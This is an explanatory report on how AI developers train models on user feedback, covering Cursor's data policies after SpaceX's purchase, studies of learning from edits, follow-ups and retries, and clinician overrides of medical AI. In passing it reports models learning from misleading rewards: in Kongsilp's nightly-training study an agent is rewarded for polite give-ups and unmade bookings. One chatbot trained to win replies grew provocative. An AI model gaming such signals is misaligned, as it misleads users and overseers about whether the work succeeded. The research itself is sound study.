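Whether Cursor trains on a customer's data depends mainly on a setting called Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, when the setting is off, the company may store and train on code, prompts and "editor actions", a category broad enough to include accepting or deleting a suggestion. When it is on, Cursor doesn't train on the customer's data, and its agreements with its model suppliers forbid them to store or train on it. However, Cursor or a supplier may still keep and investigate requests that trigger an abuse detector.

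Companies get stronger protection than individuals. Cursor's *Privacy and data* states that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and that an administrator can stop members from switching it off. At least in 2025, users of the free and Pro plans had to turn it on themselves, according to *Cursor*, a guide by the consultancy Equal Experts. One user complained in the forum thread *Where to turn off data sharing?* that the installer wouldn't continue unless the data-sharing box was ticked. Another, in *Privacy mode settings don't show until you log in*, reported that a version from July 2025 started with sharing on and hid the setting until the user logged in.

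These complaints are hard to reconcile with Cursor's terms. In the version of 3 September 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out*, Cursor promises not to train on users' content, or let anyone else do so, without their explicit agreement. On paper that is an opt-in default, but it works like an opt-out default if ticking a box that new users must tick counts as explicit agreement. Cursor may have changed the installer since those posts, so they are weak evidence about new users in late 2026. The privacy policy, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, also allows training on anything a user explicitly reports to Cursor, for example as feedback. The thumbs buttons at OpenAI and Anthropic work in a similar way.

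The settings also affect what Composer learns. Most teams presumably keep the default, so its live training must rely heavily on individual programmers, whose projects and habits may differ from those of a large company. Jackson and colleagues hope to tailor Composer to particular organisations, but an organisation would first have to let Cursor train on its code. An employee who opens the firm's code in a personal account with Privacy Mode off may let Cursor train on it even though the employer meant to withhold it.

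### Changes after the deal with SpaceX

Cursor began working with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit that makes the Grok models, in April 2026. On 8 July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a tool for coding and other work by agents rather than a consumer chatbot. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* states that the two companies trained the model together on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data that capture real developer-agent interactions". SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Cursor's announcement (2026).

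The announcement doesn't specify whose interactions these were. In an undated entry in Slack's app directory, Cursor says it may use data from people with Privacy Mode off to improve its product "but never for third-party training". SpaceXAI was still a separate company when Grok 4.5 came out. The entry may be older than the partnership, or Cursor may not regard a jointly trained model as a third party's. Either way, people who agreed to help improve a code editor could now be helping to train another company's general-purpose model.

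Cursor's published terms changed less than its ownership did. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' policies, compared the data-use page before and after a revision of 15 July. Cursor added SpaceXAI to the providers whose retention policies users should read, and removed a sentence about sharing prompts with model providers and a footnote that exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025. ConductAtlas rated the change as minor, but holders of older accounts lost a written assurance and can't tell from the new text whether the practice also changed. The clause on training was the same in ConductAtlas's copy of the September version.

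It was unclear how the old setting applied to new products. In August, Cursor switched on a code-hosting service, Origin, by default for paid plans without publishing data terms for it, as Constantin reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (2026). Cursor also launched Grok Bot, a personal agent it developed, that month. Cursor's help page includes the question of whether Privacy Mode stops xAI, SpaceX's AI business, from training on Grok Bot data, but the only answer given is that the bot is a separate product "with its own data flows". The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor's engineers had found a potential problem in the weeks before the launch, though the fact that staff investigated doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

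The new name may also cause confusion because SpaceXAI already had a coding tool called Grok Build. In one test, that earlier tool, then a separate product from Cursor, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

Cursor's records also contain answers written by other companies' models, and those companies have their own views on training. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the date. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, and that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them before. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that a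 log of OpenAI's models writing and debugging code would be valuable training data for Grok, but adds that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing the models. Programmers can still use OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, the credentials for an OpenAI account. Their requests still pass through Cursor's servers, but Cursor's no-storage agreements don't apply, and OpenAI's own policy governs what it keeps.

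## Edits, retries and follow-up messages: what experiments show

Cursor hasn't published its data or its reward formula, so outsiders can't repeat its training. Academic researchers study the same kinds of records with smaller models, using public chat logs or simulated users. Their experiments are less realistic, but they let researchers compare several ways of learning from the same edit or message. In some experiments, researchers can also check the result against a known right answer.

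### What an edit teaches depends on the editor

Misra and colleagues worked out mathematically when an edit should work best as a target to imitate, as half of a preference pair, or as a penalty. How well imitation works depends on how thoroughly people edit. Let γ be the smallest probability, across all drafts, that a user turns a draft into the ideal text. The gap between the edited texts and the ideal ones is then at most 1 − γ times the gap between the drafts and the ideal ones. If γ is 0.9, editing closes at least nine-tenths of the gap, and a model that imitates the edits can do the same. If γ is 0.2, as much as four-fifths of the gap may remain. Collecting more edits of the same kind won't help, because the model would only learn to copy incomplete edits more accurately.

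A preference pair avoids this problem because it only requires the edited text to be better than the draft. But the pairs provide little information about the answers the model might write later unless the logged texts resemble them. Using the amount of editing as a penalty seems to work best when both other methods work poorly and the penalty follows a simple pattern.

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference pairs on summaries and emails. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts, and a larger model simulated a user with hidden tastes, such as a preference for brief bullet points. The tastes varied with the type of source article, which the writing model had to infer. A thorough editor corrected every departure from these tastes, while a partial editor corrected only a random few. After training on 10,000 emails or 20,000 summaries, each model handled 200 new requests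 from a thorough editor. The table gives the average number of word changes divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
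| Imitation and pairs together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training models to imitate the edited summaries worked much better when the edits were thorough than when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Training on preference pairs worked better than imitation whenever the edits were partial, but training on pairs from thorough edits left the summaries worse than no training. Models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring.

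The method in the last row keeps all the trained models and favours whichever has needed the least editing so far, but occasionally tries the others. It wasn't the best in any column, but it avoided the worst results. Training on imitation and pairs together also avoided them, and its largest shortfall was about the same size, so the experiment doesn't clearly favour either method. Developers rarely know what kind of editors their users are, and both methods try to deal with that.

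All the editors were language models, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about real users. The difference between thorough and partial editing is more likely to carry over, because it follows from how learning by imitation works. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning on the cost because it was hard to implement.

### Edits that add new facts

The theory assumes that the ideal text depends only on the model's input. Many real edits break this assumption. When Ruth edited the email to her manager, she added that her colleague Colin would take her shift, which her prompt hadn't mentioned. A model trained to imitate her final text becomes more likely to write that a colleague has agreed to cover when nobody has. A preference pair built from the edit causes the same problem, because it ranks the text with the unsupported claim above the one without it. If the edit is counted as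 a penalty against the draft, the draft looks worse than it was, since no model could have got that detail from the prompt.

Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, tested whether several models could predict the changes users requested in real ChatGPT conversations, allowing five guesses per request. The best model, gpt-6.1-sol, guessed right for 57% of the requests that needed no new information, such as shortening a text, but for only 18% of those that did. Its overall success rate was 47%, which implies that about a quarter of the requests needed new information. In one of these, ChatGPT had polished an email asking for a training session, and the user then wanted to add that the session could take place at the team's regular Monday meeting. The study covered requests typed into a chat rather than direct edits, but people presumably add facts by hand for the same reasons.

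A developer can still keep the deletions and rewordings that the conversation supports, and leave the added words out of the training calculation. Alternatively, it can move the new fact into the prompt, so that the model learns to include Colin when the prompt mentions him. Neither study tests these remedies.

### The next message as a signal

Most users don't edit an answer in place. They type another message, and the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose learns from that message without needing a corrected text. For every token of the earlier answer, it calculates

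signal = log π(token | prompt, user's follow-up) − log π(token | prompt)

where π is the probability the model gives that token, taking into account the tokens before it. Training makes a token with a positive signal more probable and one with a negative signal less probable.

In the paper's YES-or-NO example, the user asked whether water is wet, and the model answered "YES, water is wet." The researchers show the model the user's complaint as a future message that should guide its answer.

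In a made-up example, if the probability of "YES" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal is log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05. If the probability of the comma after it falls from 0.60 to 0.03, the comma's signal is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3. Training then barely changes the "YES" but strongly discourages the model from continuing after it. A thumbs-down on the same answer would also have penalized the correct word.

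The method relies on the model understanding the complaint and on the complaint being right. If a user wrongly disputes a date and the model tends to defer to users, the correct date becomes less probable in the recalculation, and training then makes the model less likely to give that date to any user. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their signal doesn't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

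The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of the public ChatGPT log WildChat in which users complained or asked for revisions. One of the larger models, Qwen3-8B, improved slightly on every test. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following exact instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Neither of the other two models gained as much as 2 points on any test.

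The results depended on the choice of conversations. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, the AlpacaEval gain shrank by about half and the score on hard prompts fell slightly below its level before training. The damage was small partly because unrelated follow-up messages produce almost no signal. In one test, the user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", and the signal stayed near zero throughout the email.

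Simply imitating the logged answers was far worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Older ChatGPT models had written those answers, and users had shown some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A developer that trains on its own logs without looking at how people reacted could also teach its model to imitate answers that users disliked.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its starting version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Adapting this quickly is useful in a personal copy of a model, but in a shared model, one user's tastes would affect other people's answers.

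### A dispute over noisy feedback

Liu and colleagues were less successful at learning from what users say. They collected answers that users had criticised in two public chat logs and asked GPT-4o-mini to write replacements, sometimes showing it the criticism and sometimes only the original request. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the replacements, which gave four comparisons. Training on replacements written with the criticism gave better results on short test questions in three of the four comparisons, but worse results on long, detailed requests in all four. In the worst case, the score on long requests was 31.8 with the criticism and 51.7 without it. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows explicit instructions less closely.

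The automatic classifier used to find feedback also introduced errors. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. It used GPT-4o-mini, and a current model would probably do better.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful and that automated judges miss the improvement. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without feedback pointing out the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it, while feedback raised the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 43% to 78%. Telling the models only that something was wrong still raised the share of fixes by 3 to 10 percentage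 points.

The researchers also looked at real conversations where a revision written with feedback solved the user's problem and one written without it did not. When Gemini had written the revisions, an AI judge comparing the two chose the successful one in only 34% of these cases. The judge tended to reward changes of style over corrections of content. Liu and colleagues also relied on automated judges, so their results may understate what feedback can do.

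The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong. In the real conversations, an AI judge counted a problem as solved if the revision did what the user had asked, which favours revisions written with that request in view. Its verdicts also agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions, not training, and a complaint that helps fix one answer can still teach a model the wrong lesson about other requests.

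Filtering may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite criticised WildChat answers in line with the user's message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. Without filtering, training raised the score on a test built from real users' requests by 2.5 points. The gain was 23.4 points when the researchers first removed low-quality examples, including rewrites that a reward model scored below the original. An AI judge scored the test, but ten human raters also preferred the answers of the model trained on filtered data to the original model's in 73% of comparisons.

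### Why a retry is hard to read

A retry contains less information than a complaint. Jin and colleagues classified the messages in WildChat and found that about 27% repeated a request with a clarification or some feedback, and about 5% repeated it with nothing new. So roughly one in seven typed retries came without an explanation. A click on a retry button comes with no explanation unless the company asks for one.

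When a user asks for a second answer, the obvious explanation is that the first was wrong or badly written. If so, a preference pair that ranks the second answer above the first is probably right, especially if the user keeps the second.

But a user who retries may just want variety. Someone naming a kitten might press retry five times to collect ideas and then choose the first name. Suppose 60% of retries follow a disappointing answer, and the second answer is better in 80% of those cases. In the other 40%, the user only wants another version, so the second answer is better half the time. Ranking the second answer higher is then right in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%, of the pairs. A developer could still learn from millions of such pairs, but it should trust each one much less than a correction.

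The third possibility is that the prompt was poor. A user asks for "a summary", gets a full page, and asks again for a summary in two sentences. The second answer is better only because the user specified the length in the second request. If the developer attaches both answers to the first request, the model learns to give two sentences to everyone who asks for a summary. The developer should keep the second answer with the second request, or use the exchange to teach the model when to ask about length.

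Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this in one of their two logs, where the prompts that led to criticism were of lower quality than randomly chosen prompts. There was no such difference in the other log. The scheme they adopted from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) still counts every rephrased request as negative feedback on the answer.

A follow-up message can be a warning sign that a conversation failed, but in one study most conversations with follow-ups succeeded. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) examined 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students, who also reported whether they had got what they wanted. By their accounts, 30% of the conversations with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. The students chose which conversations to submit, so these rates may not be typical.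 Individual answers in the successful conversations may also have needed correcting.

The log can also look better than the outcome. One student sent 16 follow-ups and gave the conversation 4 out of 5. The student noted that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate, including citations, though nothing in the transcript showed this.

A user who doesn't retry isn't necessarily satisfied. Inexperienced users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) commonly abandoned chats that had gone wrong, and several hadn't known that they could give feedback. A developer that treats a lack of retries or feedback as approval will misjudge the users who most need better answers.

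### Learning from users every night

Mistakes like these matter more when a model keeps training on its own users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) carry out 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Every night, the system fine-tuned the model on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. The study's 127 runs lasted up to a year and differed mainly in who the judge was.

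The first tasks were purchases in a simulated online shop, scored from 0 to 100 by how well the product matched the request. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 after one week but 27 after two weeks. In year-long runs, models that judged themselves and could also read the user's reaction peaked at 52 on about the sixth day and finished the year at 5.

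Kongsilp then gave the job of judging to a separate, fixed model that saw only the user's request and reaction. An early version worked fairly well with users who reacted bluntly. With more lifelike users, three out of five runs collapsed after the first night. In one case, the model bought nothing, but the shopper warmly thanked it for trying and left, and the judge gave this reaction its top score. After training on a few cases like this, the models almost stopped buying things.

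The next version of the judge first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. On recorded reactions, the share of polite complaints and give-ups it classified as successes fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 that models reached when the judge was given the true outcome. Their scores then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of their lessons were wrong, but they were getting only about two a day, a tenth of what the judge with the true outcome accepted. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage caused the decline.

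Interpreting users' reactions correctly doesn't help when the users don't know what happened. In a second set of tasks, the model worked as a customer service agent that had to change bookings and orders in a database the customer couldn't see. Customers sincerely thanked it for changes it hadn't made or had made wrongly. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

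Misplaced thanks don't explain all of that fall, because the rate also fell, from 23% to 13%, with lessons chosen by true outcome. About three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the models already did best, so the training may have narrowed their skills. With only three runs of each kind, the final difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearest on the airline tasks, where the larger model ended at 35% with lessons chosen by true outcome and 2% with lessons chosen by customers' reactions.

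Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only if the user could check the result, and that other reactions need to be backed by something verifiable. The best evidence comes from the first night in the shop, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on a judge of users' reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that one never learned anything.

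These models were tiny, their users were simulated, and in the shop the models learned little beyond completing a purchase. The revised judge had also seen an example very close to the polite give-up that the earlier version misjudged. A large developer is unlikely to ruin a model with one bad update, because each update uses far more data. As at Cursor, large batches average out random errors, but not errors that most users share, such as thanking an agent for a booking that doesn't exist.

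### What to keep, weight, verify or drop

The results suggest treating each kind of record differently:

| Record | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about something the user can check, such as a crash or a broken format rule | Keep | The user has seen the fault |
| Thorough edit that adds no facts | Keep as a target to imitate | The final text is close to what the user needed |
| Partial edit | Keep as a preference pair | The new text is better but may still be flawed |
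| Edit that adds facts | Drop the added words, or move the facts into the prompt | The model would learn to invent them |
| Retry without explanation | Give low weight, and more if the user keeps the new answer | The user may have wanted variety |
| Reworded request | Keep the new answer with the new request only | The first prompt may have been the problem |
| Thanks for work the user can't inspect | Verify against a test, a database or an expert | Sincere thanks can follow a failure |
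| Silence, or the mere fact that the user replied | Drop | Neither shows whether the answer was good |

One experiment provides direct evidence against rewarding chatbots for getting replies. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), researchers trained chatbots on several signs of success in past conversations. The chatbot trained to get replies wrote the most controversial messages, possibly because provocation keeps people talking.

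Users can often check some parts of an answer but not others. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord can judge the letter's tone and length, but perhaps not its claim about tenancy law. If they can't, a thank-you is reasonable evidence that the tone is right but poor evidence that the legal claim is. Sorting records by conversation would miss this difference, so a developer would have to sort them by the part of the answer the user is reacting to.

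Verification also has to be more reliable than a second opinion from a similar model. Jin and colleagues got much better results by filtering with a reward model, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges often prefer an answer that still contains the error. Such a filter could remove the corrections that would help the model most. Where possible, running the code, checking the database or looking up the citation avoids this problem.

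Strict filtering has drawbacks too, because it leaves fewer examples and favours tasks such as coding and formatting, where users can easily see a fault. A model trained mainly on such tasks could get better at them while its medical or legal advice stays the same or gets worse. For that kind of advice, developers need either judgments from people who can recognise a mistake, such as clinicians who override a system's recommendation, or records of what happened afterwards.

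## Overrides by clinicians and drivers

A doctor who overrides a recommendation has medical training, has usually seen the patient, and is responsible for what happens next. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Learning from Disagreement* that overrides are among the most valuable data a clinical AI system produces. They treat each override as a preference pair that ranks the doctor's action above the system's recommendation, but much of their paper explains why a developer shouldn't read every override as a correction. They work for Altitude, a company that developed the idea while running a medical service, and they have yet to report tests of it.

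### Why clinicians override

Most of the evidence comes from electronic medical record alerts, which warn about problems such as allergies and drug interactions. Many of these alerts follow fixed rules and involve no AI. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which override rates for medication alerts ranged from 46% to 96% across studies.

How often an alert stops a prescription depends heavily on the alert's design. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital presumably reserved mandatory alerts for the worst mistakes, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a model trained with every ignored reminder labeled as a disagreement would classify almost all reminders as wrong.

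Clinicians can also respond very differently to the same alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes affect how they break down some common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% when the patient hadn't, perhaps because they reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug. A model that receives the patient's drug history could learn when the alert is unnecessary, but without that history it would learn only the overall override rate.

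Singh and colleagues sort overrides by their cause, because each cause calls for a different response:

| Reason for the override | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the system doesn't | The patient has stopped taking the tablets | Give the model that kind of information |
| The clinician disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high | Change how the model scores treatments |
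| The clinician agrees but can't act yet | There is no time to explain the drug in this visit | Leave the record out of training |
| A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a heart specialist's approval | Tell the model about the rule |
| The clinician lacks skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug | Offer support, and keep the recommendation |

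Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the system would have to infer the reason from patterns in the log, and a wrong guess can be harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends a heart failure drug that reduces hospital admissions by about a quarter, and 35 of 50 doctors override it because they aren't confident about prescribing it. A model trained on those overrides would stop recommending a drug that patients need, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias.

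Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area. They add a skill score κ, between 0 and 1, to the usual formula for preference pairs:

P(clinician's action preferred) = sigmoid((β₀ + β₁κ) × (R(action) − R(recommendation)))

R is the hidden score of each option, and the constants β₀ and β₁ set how much skill matters. Suppose β₀ is 0.1, β₁ is 0.9, and the clinician's action is better by 2 points. Under the formula, a fully skilled clinician would prefer that action 88% of the time, but a clinician with a skill score of 0 would do so only 55% of the time. Because the unskilled clinician's choices are close to chance under the formula, they barely change the model.

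The system also has to estimate κ, partly from the same overrides. A good doctor who often disagrees with a bad system could therefore get a low score, unless patients' outcomes show that the doctor was right. Singh and colleagues also propose a more detailed version of the score for supervisors. Clinicians who know that their overrides affect how supervisors judge their skill may start accepting recommendations they doubt. They would then be more like the paper's example of an uninformative clinician, who accepts 95% of recommendations.

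### How many overrides are right

In a study led by Karen Nanji, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and experts judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If a developer counted every override as an error by the system, about 40% of those labels would be wrong. For alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidneys, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate, so nearly all the labels would be wrong. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes software that learns from prescribers' responses which alerts to suppress. If that software were trained on overrides like these, it could hide the kidney warnings that doctors most needed to follow.

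The same calculation is possible for an AI system that reads X-rays. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,143 cases from a hospital where radiologists could choose to consult a fracture detector. A specialist determined the right answer in each case. The AI was right in 1,075 cases and the radiologists' reports in 1,067, and the two disagreed in 144. Only one side can be right about whether there is a fracture, so the AI must have been right in 76 of the disagreements and the radiologists in 68. A developer who counted every disagreement as a model error would mislabel 76 of the 144, or 53%.

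The radiologists' reports were 93.4% accurate overall, but all 76 of their errors were in cases where they disagreed with the AI. Those cases would change the model most if it were trained on the reports. Nobody recorded whether a radiologist had looked at the AI's answer, so some of the disagreements may not have been deliberate overrides.

Other studies give very different figures. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. But in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an expert agreed with the original report in all but two of 546 disagreements.

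How reliable overrides are as training labels depends mainly on whether the clinician or the model makes more mistakes. If both are usually right and their errors are unrelated, the share of wrong labels is roughly the clinician's error rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. About 25% of the labels are wrong when the model errs three times as often as the clinician, and about 75% when the clinician errs three times as often as the model. A developer can therefore start with a weak model and reliable overrides, then improve the model until it makes fewer mistakes than the clinicians, at which point most of the new overrides used to train it are wrong.

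### The outcome of the rejected advice

Singh and colleagues consider later access to patient outcomes an advantage of clinical systems. But the outcome data cover only what happened after the action the clinician took, not what would have happened under the rejected recommendation.

In the German breast screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software prompted radiologists to reconsider 2,233 examinations that it flagged as suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the prompts, and 204 of those (19%) led to a cancer diagnosis. If the same share of the other 1,156 women had cancer, the radiologists would have dismissed prompts about 219 cancers. The real number is probably much lower, because radiologists presumably accepted the more convincing prompts. But a woman may have no further tests after a radiologist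 rejects the prompt, so a missed cancer can go undetected for years.

Comparing patients whose doctors accepted a recommendation with those whose doctors overrode it can make helpful overrides look harmful. Suppose a system recommends sending patients home, and doctors override it for the ones who look most ill. Of the patients sent home, 2% die, compared with 6% of those kept in hospital. If 10% of the patients kept in hospital would have died at home, the overrides saved lives despite the higher death rate.

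In radiology, an expert can check an override by looking at the same image again. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports that experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the reader disagreed, 94% of all disagreements in the trial. Some patients turned out to have cancer after a reader had dismissed a positive AI finding, but the researchers knew of only a few definite mistakes by readers. An override can therefore be reasonable on the available evidence and still turn out wrong. For treatments, a reviewer can judge whether the doctor's choice was reasonable, but not how the patient would have done on the other drug.

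### When a model's errors become its training data

Accepted recommendations can also introduce errors into a model's training data. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, and the doctors switch to palliative care. The patient then dies, so the record shows a correct prediction. Retraining on that record makes the model more confident that similar patients will die. Adam, Chang and colleagues call this error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022).

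They simulated it with about 31,000 intensive care records, using a model that predicted death within 48 hours and retraining it every year. In the main simulations, every false prediction of death came true, which they call a worst case. One common way of choosing the model's cut-off score produced false alarms for 19% of the patients who would have survived. A more cautious cut-off reduced this to 9%, and the model using it was generally more accurate after the first few years.

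In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die whatever the model predicted. With a false alarm rate of 19%, the model would wrongly predict death for 171 of the other 900. If all 171 died because of the prediction, the record would show 271 deaths, 63% of them caused by the model's mistakes. With a rate of 9%, the false alarms would affect 81 patients and account for 45% of the recorded deaths. In both cases, the record would show no false alarms, so the model would look more accurate than it is.

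Hospitals often first test a model without showing staff its predictions. This can't reveal error amplification, because nobody acts on the predictions. More powerful models aren't necessarily safer. When false alarms were common, the largest neural network Adam and colleagues tested got worse much faster than a simple statistical model, because it was better at learning the false labels.

In the intensive care simulation, the crude remedy of retraining only on patients the model had not flagged worked best. More sophisticated methods for finding false labels did no better than chance on a set of credit records. Adam and colleagues also suggest asking clinicians for their opinion on a random sample of patients, before and after they see the prediction, so that the developer could exclude unreliable predictions from the update.

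Overrides can be useless as labels and still be helpful, because doctors who resist a model's mistakes help keep its mistakes out of the data that will train its successor. In one simulation, only half of a model's false predictions came true, as if doctors had ignored the rest. That model deteriorated less than one that made half as many errors but whose errors all came true.

Correct predictions can cause the opposite problem. If a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and prompt treatment prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Retraining then teaches the model to assign lower risk to patients who still need the treatment. Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied this in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025) with CHARTwatch, a warning system that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since 2020. They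 surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts, reviewed the patients' charts, and used the results to simulate retraining.

Each round of retraining reduced the model's accuracy by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Accuracy here means how well the model ranks patients who will deteriorate above those who won't. In the simulated setting closest to real use, an alert saved the patient 10% of the time. Leaving patients who had an alert but stayed well out of the training data may reduce the damage, but it also removes genuine false alarms, which the model needs to learn from.

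These effects are much smaller than the worst case, and never updating a model has drawbacks too. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without any. Developers who start again with a new model may not get clean data either. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals' existing warning systems already influence the records from which new models learn.

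### Who may change a medical model

Hospitals usually decide how an alert appears and whether to keep it, and they can use overrides to make these decisions without training a model. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* describes a nursing team that reduced interruptions by finding alerts to remove or redesign. It recommends looking at the override rate, the reasons for overrides, and patients' safety afterwards. A doctor can override a recommendation but, like other employees, may have little say in what happens to the record of the override.

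If the software counts as a medical device in the United States, its maker also needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and may need permission again to change it. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for certain changes in advance. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes may still need a new application.

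For a fracture detector, a plan might allow retraining every three months on cases where radiologists disagreed with it. The plan could require two experts to label those images without seeing the AI's answer, and block any update that makes the detector miss more fractures on a fixed test set. The maker would have to decide before collecting the data whether an override counts as a label. Cursor, by contrast, chooses its own tests for the coding model it retrains every five hours. Even with a plan, if the test set comes from a hospital where the model has already influenced treatment, error amplification could make a worse model look better.

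The FDA first issued this guidance in December 2024 and published the current version on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025). It is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA's priorities for 2026 include finishing similar guidance for medical devices in general (Hogan Lovells, *AI as health care*). An international forum of regulators has also agreed on principles to guide agencies writing their own rules for such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

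Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA has relaxed its oversight of clinical software whose recommendations a clinician can independently review. This approach relies on clinicians to catch mistakes, and high override rates don't show that they do. Oversight is also difficult when hospitals build their own models, because the deployer is also the developer. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

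### When a driver takes over

A driver may take over from a driver-assistance system to prevent a crash, but also to stop for coffee, let another car in, or avoid a junction they find frightening. If nervous drivers take over at every difficult left turn, a model that treats each takeover as a correction could develop suppression bias, learning to avoid left turns it handles well.

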